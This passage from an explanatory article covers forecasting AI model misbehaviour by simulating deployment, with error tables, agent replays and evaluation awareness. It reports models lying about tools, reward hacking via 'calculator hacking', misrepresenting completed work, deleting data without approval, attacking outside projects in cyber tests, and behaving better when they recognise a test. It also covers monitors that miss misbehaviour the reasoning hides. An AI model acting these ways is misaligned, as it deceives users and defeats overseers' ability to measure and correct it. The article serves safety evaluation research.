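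Williams and colleagues predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so an error that affected both equally would cancel out. The simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the comparison between the models was roughly right.

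### Forecast rates against no change

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, but the largest errors were roughly ten times worse. The table shows GPT-5.4's rates per 100,000 replies in seven of the categories.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
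|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation successfully forecast the rate of lying about tools, which more than tripled, to within 5%. For fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, assuming no change would have been more accurate than using the simulation's forecasts.

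Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a correlation will be high whenever common misbehaviours stay common and rare ones stay rare. For the 20 categories of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

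The preregistered test likewise found no advantage over assuming no change (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of replies checked and *K* is the number that misbehaved. Lower scores are better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common misbehaviours affect this score much more than rare ones, and three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for about four fifths of the differences between the two methods. The test therefore provides little evidence about the other 17 categories.

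The comparison between the simulation and the challenging prompts had a p-value of 0.20 until the researchers found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After all corrections, the simulation still predicted rates better than the prompts did (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

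Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these changes, but nobody can identify them in advance. Selecting them afterwards also guarantees that the no-change forecast is off by at least that factor in every category compared.

A compromise would be to multiply the old model's real rate by the relative change in the simulation. For hateful content, this gives 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 39 than the original forecast of 25. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with enough published data, the forecasts would have been off by a factor of about 1.4 on average (geometric mean), compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for assuming no change. These differences are small and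 the calculation uses known outcomes, so the result only justifies registering such a forecast for a future release.

### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a type of reward hacking in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In the roughly 700,000 conversations checked after release, those rates correspond to about 12 cases and about 250 cases.

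An error like this can arise because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because users' conversations have changed since the old model. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. They then made three comparisons:

- **Environment error** is the difference between this extra simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate. The model and the conversations are the same, so the environment must cause the difference.
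- **Conversation error** is the difference between the simulations with old and new conversations. The model and the environment are the same in both.
- **Full error** is the difference between the original forecast and the real rate.

The two component errors can partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 with new conversations and 15 with old ones. The simulated environment halves the rate and the old conversations raise it by half, so the forecast of 15 is only a quarter too low. If the developer fixed only the environment, the forecast would rise to 30 and become less accurate.

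For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test software generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software, a mismatch they have since fixed.

That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and conversation error could be much larger for a model that people use in new ways. Rates of misbehaviour also typically varied more from week to week for a single model than between releases, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

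Later releases have not yet provided a second test of the forecast rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company changed the simulation too much to check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the new model may edit a file or query a service that has since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also do damage. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents.

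Realism was measured by showing a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated run half the time. The judge picked it in only 11.6% of cases when the imitating model had no extra help, and in 49.5% when that model had access to the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

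A realistic simulation can still give a wrong forecast, and forecasts for agents have had only one rough check. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. The company reports increases "of similar magnitude" in real internal use, but gives no figures. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's work.

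OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few flags, the true reduction could be from about 27% to 70%. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did. Some of the reduction could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

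### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but would often mislead someone choosing between two models.

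In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed. The average raw error in those categories was about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme errors may dominate that average, since they reported a mean error of only 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories. Still, it makes sense that short chats from 2023 would poorly predict how agents behave in 2026.

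Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge model found any problem in their replies to WildChat users. Among 11 models, this ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with one based on Petri, the tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults such as hallucination drive both rankings, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious harms. A less cautious explanation is that behaviour in ordinary chats predicts behaviour in high-stakes situations.

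### Evaluation awareness

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. Recognising a test is called *evaluation awareness*, and Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2.

| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
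| The model's reasoning mentions that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times of the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times of the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |

The first measure shows that the model *can* recognise traditional tests when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while it was answering. The other two measures cover the original reasoning, but they miss any awareness the model doesn't put into words.

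Newer models may be better at recognising simulated conversations. In the 54,218 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. The comparison isn't exact, because several models produced the original work. But a developer can't assume that GPT-5.2's low rates in chats still apply to a more capable agent.

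### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

If models behave better when they recognise a test, a change in how often they recognise tests can look like a change in safety. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured unsafe rate is 3%. A new model that behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests would score 1.4% and look more than twice as safe, although both would act unsafely in about 5% of runs in deployment.

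The evidence for such an effect is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of what happens when a model's reasoning mentions a test. The review reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning about being tested made models take fewer covert actions.

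A model may behave differently because it is being tested, even if it never mentions the test. The same review describes an experiment in which models trained on documents about how safety tests work then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate things to measure.

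GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate of serious misalignment than GPT-5.6 Sol. To check whether awareness of being tested explained the difference, OpenAI compared the models only on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags. This makes it less likely that awareness stated in their reasoning caused the improvement, but unstated awareness could still have caused it.

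Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it decides its actions will have no real consequences. In simulated cybersecurity challenges run by AISI, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI could not tell whether this affected its actions. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their authority.

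### Rare harms and new uses

A replay of ordinary conversations seldom reveals very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations, yet would happen about ten times in 100 million real ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations where serious failures seem likely and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling, but they have not yet tested this.

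Finding a new kind of misbehaviour also depends on the automatic search. The search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, and the researchers calculated that it would probably have found any that occurred at least once in 35,000 replies. This calculation assumes that the search never misses a kind of misbehaviour with ten or more examples. The main evidence for that assumption is that a search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found calculator hacking, which was unusually common in that model.

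A forecast can match the rate measured after release even when both are wrong, because both rely on the same automatic grader. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half their true values.

The method can only replay work that people have already given to an earlier model. If nobody trusted that model with a week-long job, the company that wants to leave its agent alone for a week will have no such jobs to replay. It could replay shorter jobs and monitor the first longer ones closely, but it could not check a forecast for the longer jobs against earlier releases.
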